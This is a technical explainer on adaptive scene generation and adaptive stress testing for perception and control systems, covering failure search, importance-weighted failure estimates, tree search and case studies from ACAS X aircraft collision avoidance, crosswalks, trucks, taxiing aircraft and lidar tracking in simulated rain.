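# Adaptive scene generation for testing AI perception: feedback loops, failure search and unbiased evaluation

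## How a test loop works and why its failure rate misleads

A perception system turns sensor data into a description of a machine's surroundings. In a car, it takes camera images or laser scans and outputs the positions of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. Engineers usually test such a system on a fixed set of recorded images labeled by hand. This works badly for rare situations, such as someone stepping into the road at night in heavy rain, because recordings are scarce and staging them is dangerous. Synthetic scenes can make up for the shortage. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenic*, a paper on a programming language for describing scenes, that a simulator can produce correctly labeled test data in bulk and let the designer control how often each condition appears.

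An engineer can list test scenes in advance or draw them at random. In adaptive scene generation, a program makes a scene, runs the perception system on it, and uses the result to choose the next scene. This tends to find many more errors than random testing in the same computing time, but people can easily mistake the share of failed tests for a measure of how safe the system is.

### The parts of the loop

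In this example, the *system under test* is a detector that receives one camera image and outputs boxes around pedestrians, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector stays fixed while the loop runs. Fremont and colleagues define a *scene* as a configuration of objects in space at one point in time, together with their features. The *scene parameters* are the quantities that the tester allows to vary, here the hour, the rain rate, the pedestrian's distance from the camera and the colour of the pedestrian's coat. A *scene generator*, here a renderer, turns one setting of these parameters into an image. Because the generator placed the pedestrian, the correct answer is known without manual labelling.

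The *oracle* is the rule that decides whether a test passes. Here, the test fails if no box with a confidence of at least 0.5 covers the pedestrian. The *score*, called fitness in work on genetic search, is a number that shows how close the scene came to causing a failure, for instance the confidence of the best box on the pedestrian. A loop needs a score as well as an oracle because if one scene in ten thousand fails, pass/fail results alone give the search almost no guidance. A confidence that drops from 0.9 to 0.6 as the rain thickens shows that the search should try heavier rain. The *update rule* turns the scores into new scene parameters.

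In an example iteration, the loop starts with twenty random scenes, and the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them. The lowest confidences are 0.58 (eleven at night, steady rain, 35 metres, grey coat) and 0.64 (dusk, dry, 50 metres, black coat). The update rule selects these two scenes as parents and combines them, taking the hour and the rain from the first and the distance and the coat from the second, then changes the distance from 50 to 47 metres. The generator renders the new scene. The best box on the pedestrian has a confidence of 0.41, so the oracle returns a failure. The scene goes into the archive, and because its score is the lowest so far, it also becomes a parent in the next round.

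Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, run this cycle on a complete driving system, Autoware Mini. In their emergency-braking scenario, a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car. The search varies the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Latin hypercube sampling generates the first 20 scenarios, spreading them evenly over the range of each parameter. After that, selection favours scenarios with better scores, crossover mixes the parameters of two parent scenarios, and mutation perturbs each parameter with a probability of 0.33. The search runs for three hours in total. A typical score in this kind of search is the smallest distance between the car and anyone else on the road.

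*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines a search-based testing problem as a tuple (T, D, F, O), where T is the system under test, D is the domain of allowed parameter values, F is a function that gives each test one or more scores, and O is an oracle that maps those scores to pass or fail. In its lane-keeping example, the score is the car's largest distance from the centre line, and the test fails when that distance exceeds a threshold. The tuple omits the update rule because the tester can choose it freely. Genetic search is one option. Fremont and colleagues describe another, in which the tester starts with a probability distribution over the parameters and an optimiser shifts it towards values that tend to produce failures.

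The choice of oracle can change which scenes a test loop favors. Fremont and colleagues tested a car detector, SqueezeDet, on rendered scenes at sunny noon and at rainy midnight. Precision, the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, was 85.7% at noon and 72.8% at midnight. Recall, the share of cars that the detector found, fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%. A loop whose oracle counts only missed cars would therefore favor rainy midnights very little, while one that also counts boxes matching no real car would quickly focus on them.

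### Loops that only sound similar

The term "closed loop" has two meanings that are easily confused. *Synthetic data generation for the continuous development and testing* (Schuster, Hagmanns and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a cycle in which the analysis of test results drives the next batch of scenes. The paper's prototype, which rendered landfill sites for an excavator that had to spot barrels, still drew its parameter values at random, so test results did not yet drive its scenes. In driving research, "closed-loop simulation" usually means that the vehicle's own actions change what it meets next during a single run. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts NAVSIM v1, where the driving policy plans once from recorded observations and nothing in the scene reacts, with Bench2Drive, where the policy keeps driving among traffic that responds to it.

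A test can have either property without the other. The emergency-braking search has both, because the car's braking changes the scene during each run and the results of finished runs determine the next ones. An adaptive test loop can also test a pedestrian detector on still images, even though the detector's output doesn't change the scene. A closed-loop driving benchmark with a fixed list of routes is not adaptive.

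Feedback can also be about the scene instead of the system under test. *ARISE* (Poddubnyy, Vozniak and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write driving scenes as Scenic programs and returns compiler and simulator errors to it until the program runs. With this loop, 78% of the scripts run without human help, against 1.4% for the single-pass tool it builds on. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) refines a generator of tests with sensor and hardware faults in a similar way. Part of its feedback records whether the fault degraded the tested car's driving, but only during development, and the finished generator writes each test in one pass without feedback. Adaptive testing uses the detector's own errors, because a compile error does not show where a detector is weak.

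### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two produce examples that engineers can inspect and fix. The decision to release or certify a system requires the estimated probability.

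A system's *failure probability* is the chance that it fails on a scene drawn from its *operating distribution*, which is how often each kind of scene occurs in the conditions the system is meant for. The *search failure rate* is the share of the loop's own tests that fail, and it depends on the search method as well as the system. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the search method raised the failure rate of one driving system, Interfuser, by 187% over random testing and that of another, Transfuser, by 37%, although neither system had changed. Because the increases differed so much, these rates would not give a fair comparison of the two systems either.

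*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sensibly treats the search failure rate as a measure of the generator's efficiency, since a high rate means the generator wastes little computing time on uneventful runs. The rate is misleading when a tester reports it as a property of the car. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes this criticism of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark that adds up failures from ordinary and critical test cases with no explanation of how the mix relates to real-world frequencies.

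Finding failures and estimating how often they occur are conflicting aims. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) explains why for neural networks. Failures are about as rare in tests that represent ordinary use as in ordinary use itself, so most of the labelling effort goes into tests the network passes, while tests chosen to expose failures no longer represent ordinary use. The paper's method partly resolves this conflict by looking for likely errors in a pool of operational images and correcting the accuracy estimate for that selection. With the same number of tests, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise.

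### A worked example

Suppose 95% of the pedestrian detector's use is in daytime, where it fails on 0.1% of scenes, and the other 5% is on rainy nights, where it fails on 10%. Its failure probability is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.595%, or about one scene in 168.

In this example, the test loop's update rule moves towards rain and darkness because they lower the detector's score, and 80% of the tests end up on rainy nights. The distribution from which a loop draws its tests is called the *proposal distribution*. Here, 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 0.1% = 8.02% of the tests fail, more than thirteen times the failure probability.

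To undo the shift, the tester gives each test an *importance weight*: its probability under the operating distribution, p, divided by its probability under the proposal distribution, q. A rainy-night test gets 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625 and a daytime test gets 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the number N of all tests:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} \, \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}$$

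For 10,000 tests the expected numbers are these:

| | Daytime | Rainy night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Share of the loop's tests | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Failures | 2 | 800 | 802 (8.02%) |
| Importance weight | 4.75 | 0.0625 | |
| Weighted failures | 9.5 | 50 | 59.5 (0.595%) |

The weights give the right failure rate on average, but the estimate from a single run is less precise than it appears in the table. One daytime failure counts as much as 76 night-time ones, and a run produces only two daytime failures on average. About one run in seven will have none and give an estimate near 0.50%, while a run with four will give one near 0.69%. If the tests are independent, the standard error is about 0.069 percentage points, compared with 0.077 for ten thousand scenes drawn directly from the operating distribution. The loop therefore finds thirteen times as many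 failures as direct sampling, but its estimate is only slightly more precise. A tester who cared only about the estimate would draw roughly two thirds of the tests from daytime, which reduces the standard error to 0.045. This is why methods for estimating rare crash probabilities train their proposal distribution specifically to make the estimate precise.

Corso and colleagues state that the correction also requires the proposal distribution to give some probability to every scene that can occur and cause a failure. A loop that dropped daytime scenes altogether would estimate a failure rate of 0.5%, and no weighting could recover the missing 0.095 percentage points.

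Two weights are also not enough for a real search, because they work only if the loop draws rainy-night scenes in the proportions in which they occur. Once an update rule has found failures with black coats at 47 metres, it will keep generating similar scenes. Each scene therefore needs its own weight, and to calculate it the tester has to know how likely the loop was to choose that scene. In a genetic search, the tester usually can't work out this probability, because each scene depends on which scenes survived earlier rounds. The failures are then still useful for debugging, but the tester can't use them to estimate a failure rate.

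Errors in the assumed operating distribution can also distort the estimated failure probability. If rainy nights make up 8% of use instead of 5%, the detector's failure probability is 0.89%. Because a tester has to infer the distribution from limited operational samples and prior assumptions, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) represents it by intervals.

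Scenes at night or in bad weather can be easier for a perception system than scenes by day or in clear weather. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a miss ratio of 0.17% at night and 0.67% by day, and of 0.27% in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. The night figure may be too low, because distant signs are harder to verify in the dark. Still, a tester who oversampled night scenes by hand for that system could well have made the test easier. An adaptive loop has an advantage over a fixed list of scenes because it measures difficulty as it runs.

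### Invalid tests and tests that fit one system

A loop can mislead in three ways, and importance weights address only one of them, the oversampling of hard scenes. Another is the production of invalid tests. A *valid test* is a scene that is realistic enough to matter and whose correct answer matches the oracle's. If the renderer puts the pedestrian behind a wall, the detector correctly reports nobody, but the oracle returns a failure and the scene gets the lowest possible score. The update rule then produces more scenes like it. A loop that searches for low scores therefore also searches for defects in the generator, whether that is a driving simulator or an image-generation model.

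Defects of this kind can be common. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco counted a lane-keeping failure as valid only if it recurred in all three of their simulators. Of the failures found by searching with a single simulator, 47% passed that check, compared with 70% when the search scored each road on two simulators at once. The check would still miss a flaw common to all three simulators. Oracles also make mistakes. *DriveFuzz*, an automated testing tool, recorded at least one failure in 169 of 1,000 runs. A manual audit in *Bug2Scenario* (2026) found that 13 of those 169 runs had the wrong combination of failure labels and marked another 19 as uncertain.

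The tests are also fitted to one detector. The loop selected rain, black coats and 47 metres because this detector's confidence fell under those conditions. Another detector may miss cyclists at dusk instead, and could pass every scene in the archive while failing more often on the road than this one.

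## Adaptive stress testing: from aircraft collision avoidance to cars

The genetic search in the emergency-braking example keeps the scenes that come closest to a crash, however rare they are. This can waste an engineer's time, since almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are also likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and its use on an aircraft collision avoidance system. Other researchers have since applied it to cars, trucks, ships, an aircraft that steers by camera, and a lidar tracking system in simulated rain.

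The emergency-braking search sets its scene parameters before the run starts, whereas adaptive stress testing picks new values at every time step, while the system under test is reacting to the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues call these values *disturbances*. A disturbance can be a gust of wind, an error in a sensor reading, a pedestrian's acceleration or a pilot's next manoeuvre. The tester writes a probability model from expert knowledge or fits one to data. This model gives the likelihood p(x | s) of each disturbance x in simulation state s.

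### The most likely path to a failure

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of a task made up of successive decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and action (possibly at random), and a reward for each step. A *reinforcement learning* agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. Here the agent controls the car's surroundings, whereas in most driving research it drives the car. The state describes the whole simulation, an action is a disturbance, and the simulator, which contains the system under test, computes the next state.

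If E is the set of states that the oracle counts as failures, the aim is to find the disturbances that solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

The agent receives this reward:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{at the end of a run that failed} \\ -d & \text{at the end of a run that did not fail} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

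R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the *miss distance*, a score such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the likelihood of a path is a product. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and maximising that sum also maximises the product because a larger product always has a larger logarithm.

For a two-step example, take a car that is approaching a pedestrian. In each step, the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position has no error (probability 0.90), a small error (0.09) or a large one (0.01). The car crashes if the first error is large, or if both steps have an error of any size. Three of the nine possible paths are:

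| Errors | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 0.8100 | −0.211 | Misses by 3 m |
| Small, small | 0.0081 | −4.816 | Crash |
| Large, none | 0.0090 | −4.711 | Crash |

A small error is the more likely first step, but the whole path from it to a crash is less likely. The agent therefore has to compare whole paths, and their sums give the correct ranking.

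The bonus also has to be large enough. With R_E = 0 and d in metres, the harmless path has a total reward of −0.211 − 3 = −3.211, higher than the best crash's −4.711, so the agent would learn to avoid crashes. With R_E = 100, the best crash scores 95.289. Every crash gets the same bonus, so only the log-probabilities distinguish one crash from another, and the agent learns to find likelier crashes. Later versions of the method have the same effect by giving a failure a reward of zero and subtracting something like 10,000 from every run without one.

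Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that finding the most likely failure is useful partly because its probability is an upper bound on that of every other failure. This bound holds for each individual path if the search has found the true maximum. It does not bound the total failure probability, which is the sum over all failing paths. In the example, five of the nine paths end in a crash, and their probabilities add up to 0.019, about twice the probability of the most likely crash. In a simulation with fifty steps and continuous disturbances, the gap could be much larger.

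### Searching through random seeds

The search needs very little access to the simulator. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, list four functions:

- Initialize loads a starting state.
- Step advances the simulation by one time step with the chosen disturbance.
- IsTerminal tells the search whether the run is over.
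- IsFailure tells it whether the current state is a failure.

Lee and colleagues manage with three, because their Step function also returns the failure flag, along with the likelihood and the miss distance.

Their aircraft system was a compiled program with a hidden internal memory, so the agent could not observe the state it needed to choose its actions. They solved this by making each action a random seed, which is a set of integers that starts a random number generator. The simulator draws the disturbance from the seed, and the same seed always produces the same disturbance. Replaying the list of seeds used so far brings the simulation back to exactly the same point, so the list can replace the hidden state. But neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make small adjustments to a promising disturbance.

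To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*. The tree starts from the initial state, and each branch is a seed that the search has tried there. A run follows the tree downwards, and at each point s it takes the seed x with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

Q is the average total reward that earlier runs collected from that point on after choosing x. N(s) counts the visits to the point, and N(s,x) counts how often the search chose x there. The second term is large for seeds with few trials, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. When the run leaves the tree, the search adds one new point, completes the run with random seeds, and uses the result to update Q at every point along the way. It also stores the best complete run so far, since that run may well have ended with random seeds outside the tree.

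Because there are so many seeds, a search that could try a new one at every visit would never identify which of the old ones were good. The search therefore adds a seed at a point only while that point has fewer than kN(s)^α seeds. With the aircraft study's settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.

### Near collisions between aircraft

The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, the planned replacement for TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, which came from a statistical model built on radar data from the whole US airspace. Pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The simulated sensors had no noise,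 so the study tested decisions more than perception, although ACAS X does have to estimate the other aircraft's motion from its range, bearing and altitude.

Using tree search, Lee and colleagues found a near collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs for each. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none.

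Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before one pilot had reacted, so that pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found a flaw in how the systems coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs, and in rare cases every aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two. All three then get an instruction to hold the same climb rate, and they converge without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real defects.

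The 18% is a search failure rate. A later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of that figure, on nearly six million encounters from the same airspace model. The likelihoods that the search reports are probability densities. The value for the altitude-crossing encounter, 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, can help to rank it among similar encounters but doesn't measure how many flights end that way.

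### Failures that another system avoids

Engineers replacing a system also want to know where the new one does worse than the old one. Lee and colleagues' differential version runs the new system and the old one, the baseline, in two simulators side by side, with the same seeds. The agent gains R_E if the new system fails and loses R_E if the baseline fails. Its reward also subtracts the new system's miss distance, adds the baseline's, and adds the log-probabilities of both paths. The search therefore favors encounters in which the new system has a near collision while the baseline keeps the aircraft well apart. A simpler alternative is to find failures of the new system and replay them on the baseline, but then the baseline doesn't influence the search.

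The search covered 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. With ACAS X as the system under test, 28 paths contained a near collision that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, there were 39.

Several of the 28 cases result from a deliberate tradeoff. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to reduce unnecessary alerts, which can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. In one case, the aircraft crossed three times before the near collision.

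Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that TCAS had 39.3% more failures than ACAS X, because random simulation also favours ACAS X. The two methods do agree on which system does better, but the percentage means little because the ten paths from one encounter can be near copies of each other. Counting encounters instead of paths gives 22 against 10. The random simulations are much better evidence of how the two systems compare, and they put the near-collision risk of ACAS X between 17% and 54% below that of TCAS. The search contributed individual examples of failure, and its results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in 2018.

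### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car follows a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for keeping a safe distance in traffic, which treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as the vehicle ahead. At every step the agent sets each pedestrian's acceleration (two numbers) and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity (four numbers). This is closer to a perception test than the aircraft study was, but the simulation has no camera images or laser scans, and the errors are added to correct measurements.

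Koren and colleagues compared tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs an average value for each disturbance. Both methods replaced the log-probability with a penalty that grows with a disturbance's distance from the average one, relative to its normal spread, so a reward closer to zero means a more likely crash.

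| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search, simulator steps | Tree search, reward | Neural network, simulator steps | Neural network, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues' claim that the network needed less than 1% of the tree search's steps holds for the top and bottom rows, but in the middle row the network needed 43%. The tree search numbers are the average of 100 runs multiplied by 100, to account for the effort needed to be confident in the result. A single tree search found a crash after about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps on average, so in the middle row it needed far fewer steps than the network.

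A better argument for the network is that it found more likely crashes. In tree search, one seed sets all the disturbances in a step, so the search couldn't move the pedestrian while keeping the sensor noise at zero, and small errors added up along the path. Even after Koren and colleagues removed this noise from the calculation, tree search scored −71, −15 and −104, still worse than the network in every row.

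This network needed the simulator's internal state as input and had to be retrained for each starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) replaced it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its only inputs are the starting conditions and its own previous action. A single network can then cover a range of starting conditions, such as every distance between car and crosswalk from about 26 to 44 metres.

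### Disturbing a camera image

An agent that set every pixel of an image would have too many actions to explore, so Julian and colleagues reduced the choice to one number per step. They tested a small neural network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Once a second, the network receives an image from a camera on the wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and outputs a rudder command. The agent chooses δ, the largest change allowed to any pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the direction in which to push the rudder. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then calculates which change within that limit moves the rudder command furthest that way. The method can treat the simulator as a black box, but Marabou needs the network's weights.

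In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the centre line after twenty seconds. A deviation of more than ten metres counted as a failure, and with a δ of 0.04 the search caused one in 11 steps. At 0.035, pushing constantly in one direction was not enough, so the search steered the aircraft right first and then sharply left. The aircraft crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues suspected that the gap mattered, so they replayed the attack from other starting points. The aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway only when it crossed in a gap. Engineers can fix a weakness this specific, for instance by adding more images of the gaps to the training data.

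The probabilities here are a weaker guide to what would happen in practice than they were for the aircraft encounters. Julian and colleagues assign each disturbance a probability that depends only on δ, so small changes count as likely, but Marabou always picks the most harmful pattern of that size. When they instead used the worst of 5,000 random patterns at each step, with the same δ of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within five metres of the centre line. Natural camera noise would be very unlikely to produce the patterns that caused the failures. Skid marks and puddles might produce similar patterns, but Julian and colleagues did not test them.

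### Repeated and unavoidable failures

The pedestrian was to blame for the crash in two of Koren and colleagues' three crosswalk cases, and they concede that such crashes give the car's designer no insight. The other case, with one pedestrian starting 4 metres away, exposed a fault in the car, which ignores people until they are on the road.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran tree search on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians and collected 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. This is unsurprising, because the reward treats every collision as a failure, whoever caused it. Once the search has found a likely collision, slight variations on it score almost as high.

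Corso and colleagues tried two changes. One restricts what counts as a failure, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. A collision counts only if the car broke these rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. In their test with one pedestrian, most collisions under the original reward were not the car's fault. Under the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise made the car fail to brake at all for a pedestrian in front of it. But the results depend on the rules' parameters. Corso and colleagues set the car's reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay, and a real car would need a different value.

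The other change leaves the oracle alone and rewards variety. The method divides each trajectory into a fixed number of segments, takes the average position in each, and measures how far apart two trajectories are on average. A new failure earns more the further it is from the best ones found so far. In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, this gave:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for variety |
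|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car moves too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Car follows the other car too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the cars, but most still did not. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work. A reward for variety also weakens the original aim, because the search may now return an unusual failure instead of a likely one.

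### A commercial truck and a ship

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the trucking company Torc Robotics, compares the Intelligent Driver Model with a commercial truck planner on a simulated highway. In random runs with noisy position readings, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed 40.1% of the time, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs. The study then used adaptive stress testing on the commercial planner. A vehicle merges into the truck's lane, and the testing agent adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. After 1,000 training runs, 94.6% of 300 test runs ended in a collision.

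The failure rate depended heavily on the learning algorithm's settings. In short trials with the same truck planner, it was 96% at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 3% at 0.001.

Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce many different failures in proportion to their likelihood. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced the method because a search for a single maximum tends to miss other kinds of failure. On the truck, diffusion-based sampling caused only 9 collisions in 300 runs, but these were much more likely under the noise model, with an average log-probability of −1,491 against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Although adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure, it found comparatively unlikely ones, and its noise profiles even contained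 errors to the right that did not contribute to the crash.

To separate out unavoidable crashes, Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each one. In four of the nine collisions, the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², more than the truck can manage, so they attributed only the other five to the planner. This check is much simpler than the formal driving rules, but it considers only braking.

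In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) train an agent to steer several ships towards one with a collision avoidance system. The simulation combines closed models from different suppliers, so the agent observes only part of the state and uses a recurrent network to keep track of past observations. The reward discourages abrupt turns so that the ships it steers behave plausibly. The trained agent remained effective against another version of the collision avoidance system. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes another application, in which the disturbances are changes to the prompts of language models that act as planners, such as DeepSeek-R1.

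### What an empty search shows

The search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed it. It must have missed some, because the longer the tree search ran, the more near collisions it found. Formal verification can prove that a model has no failures, but it does not scale to systems this large.

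The taxiing experiments contain an even clearer miss. With two possible actions per step, a full-strength push to either side at a δ of 0.035, tree search found a failure with a log-likelihood of −148. With six possible actions, including the same two, it returned one with −250, missing the more likely failure that was still available. Julian and colleagues also found a failure at a δ of 0.028 and none at 0.027. The network may be safe at 0.027, or the search may have missed a failure there too.

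Random tests without a failure are more informative. If a system fails with probability p, it passes 1,000 independent tests drawn from the operating distribution with probability (1 − p)^1000. This drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.30\%$$

If a system passes all 1,000 tests, a tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of tests.

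The calculation does not work for an adaptive search, because the search uses earlier results to choose each test. Suppose the pedestrian detector from the previous section always fails in the low sun just after dawn, which makes up 1% of its use. An adaptive loop starts with twenty random scenes, and there is an 82% chance that none of them is at dawn. Rain lowers the detector's confidence, so the loop runs the other 980 tests on rainy nights, and the detector passes them all. Its failure probability is still at least 1%, more than three times the limit that 1,000 random passes would have given. A set of 1,000 independent random scenes would miss dawn only about once in 23,000 attempts. More adaptive tests would not help if they were all on rainy nights too.

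A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same search, with the same settings, has already found a defect the engineers knew about or planted. Even then, it doesn't measure the probability of failure, so it makes sense to run random tests as well, as Warner and colleagues did. Their 2,000 random runs without a collision put the truck's failure probability below about 0.15% for that manoeuvre and noise model, and the two searches showed that it is not zero.

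## Finding likely tracking failures in simulated rain

The aircraft, car and truck studies searched for physical events, such as a collision or an aircraft drifting off its taxiway. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) extends adaptive stress testing to perception errors, such as placing a stationary car in the wrong lane, which can happen even while everyone on the road drives safely. Its method, Perception Adaptive Stress Testing (PAST), searches for likely patterns of rain that make a car's perception system lose track of other vehicles or wrongly predict where they are heading.

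### Errors that develop over time

PAST changes the system's estimate of the world and leaves the true state unaffected. The traffic comes from a recording and is identical in every run, while the disturbances alter what the car's lidar appears to measure. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points.

The system under test has three parts. PointPillars, a neural network, draws a box around each vehicle in the point cloud. AB3DMOT links the boxes from successive lidar sweeps into tracks. It uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each vehicle's next position from its estimated motion and then corrects the prediction with the new box. CoverNet predicts where each tracked vehicle will go by ranking a fixed set of possible paths.

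The search has to choose a sequence of disturbances and let the errors pass through all three parts of this pipeline, because testing the detector on single sweeps would not show how well the whole pipeline works. A tracker can keep following a vehicle after one missed box, but several in a row can make it drop the vehicle. An error that looks minor in one box can also make the predicted path very inaccurate.

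### Fifteen missing points

Delecki and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a single car that is turning left and gradually disappearing from view. A simple rule replaces the rain: each of the m lidar points on the car disappears with probability θ = 0.1, independently of the others. The likelihood of losing a particular set of n points is

$$p = \theta^{n}(1-\theta)^{m-n}$$

Each additional missing point makes a pattern nine times less likely, because 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9. The most likely failure is therefore the one with the fewest missing points. A run fails if the estimated position is more than 2 metres off, if the tracker loses the car, or if CoverNet's most probable path ends more than 15 metres from the car's true final position.

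Early in the search, PAST removed points in every sweep. It eventually found that removing 15 points from the front of the car in the third sweep was enough to make the detector get the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees. CoverNet then predicted that the car would drive off in the opposite direction. A box turned by 180 degrees covers the same ground, so this error would hardly change the result of an oracle that only measured overlap with the true box.

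For comparison, Delecki and colleagues ran Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), an adversarial attack that uses the detector's internal features to find the points it relies on most, then removes them until the detector fails. ISO removed 112 points, some in every sweep. The detector never found the car, so the system made no prediction about it. If both methods had the same points to choose from, the 97 extra removals make ISO's path more than 10⁹² times less likely.

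"Likely" here refers to the probability of one exact pattern of missing points. Under this rule, a car with 100 points loses ten in an average sweep, but the most likely single pattern has no missing points and occurs about once in 38,000 sweeps. A search for the most likely path therefore favours sweeps with unusually little damage beyond what causes the failure. This makes the cause easy to inspect, but a typical failure under the same rule would have many more missing points.

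### Adding rain to recorded traffic

The main experiment used 123 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, was recorded in clear weather, and comes with labelled boxes that supply the correct answers. They come from the validation set, so the networks were not tested on data they may have memorised in training.

The rain comes from a physics-based model that Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, developed to add weather to clear recordings. LISA first calculates how much the rain weakens the light. The returning power from an object at distance R falls by a factor of e^(−2αR), where α depends on the number and size of the drops at a given rain rate. By a standard approximation, an object 50 metres away loses about 20% of its signal at 20 mm of rain per hour and 30% at 40 mm. LISA then places random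 drops in each laser beam and calculates how much light they reflect. Each original point has one of three outcomes:

- The point disappears if the returns from the object and the drops are all too weak to detect.
- The point jumps to a drop if that drop's return is stronger than the object's.
- Otherwise the point stays where it was, with a weaker signal and a small random error in its distance.

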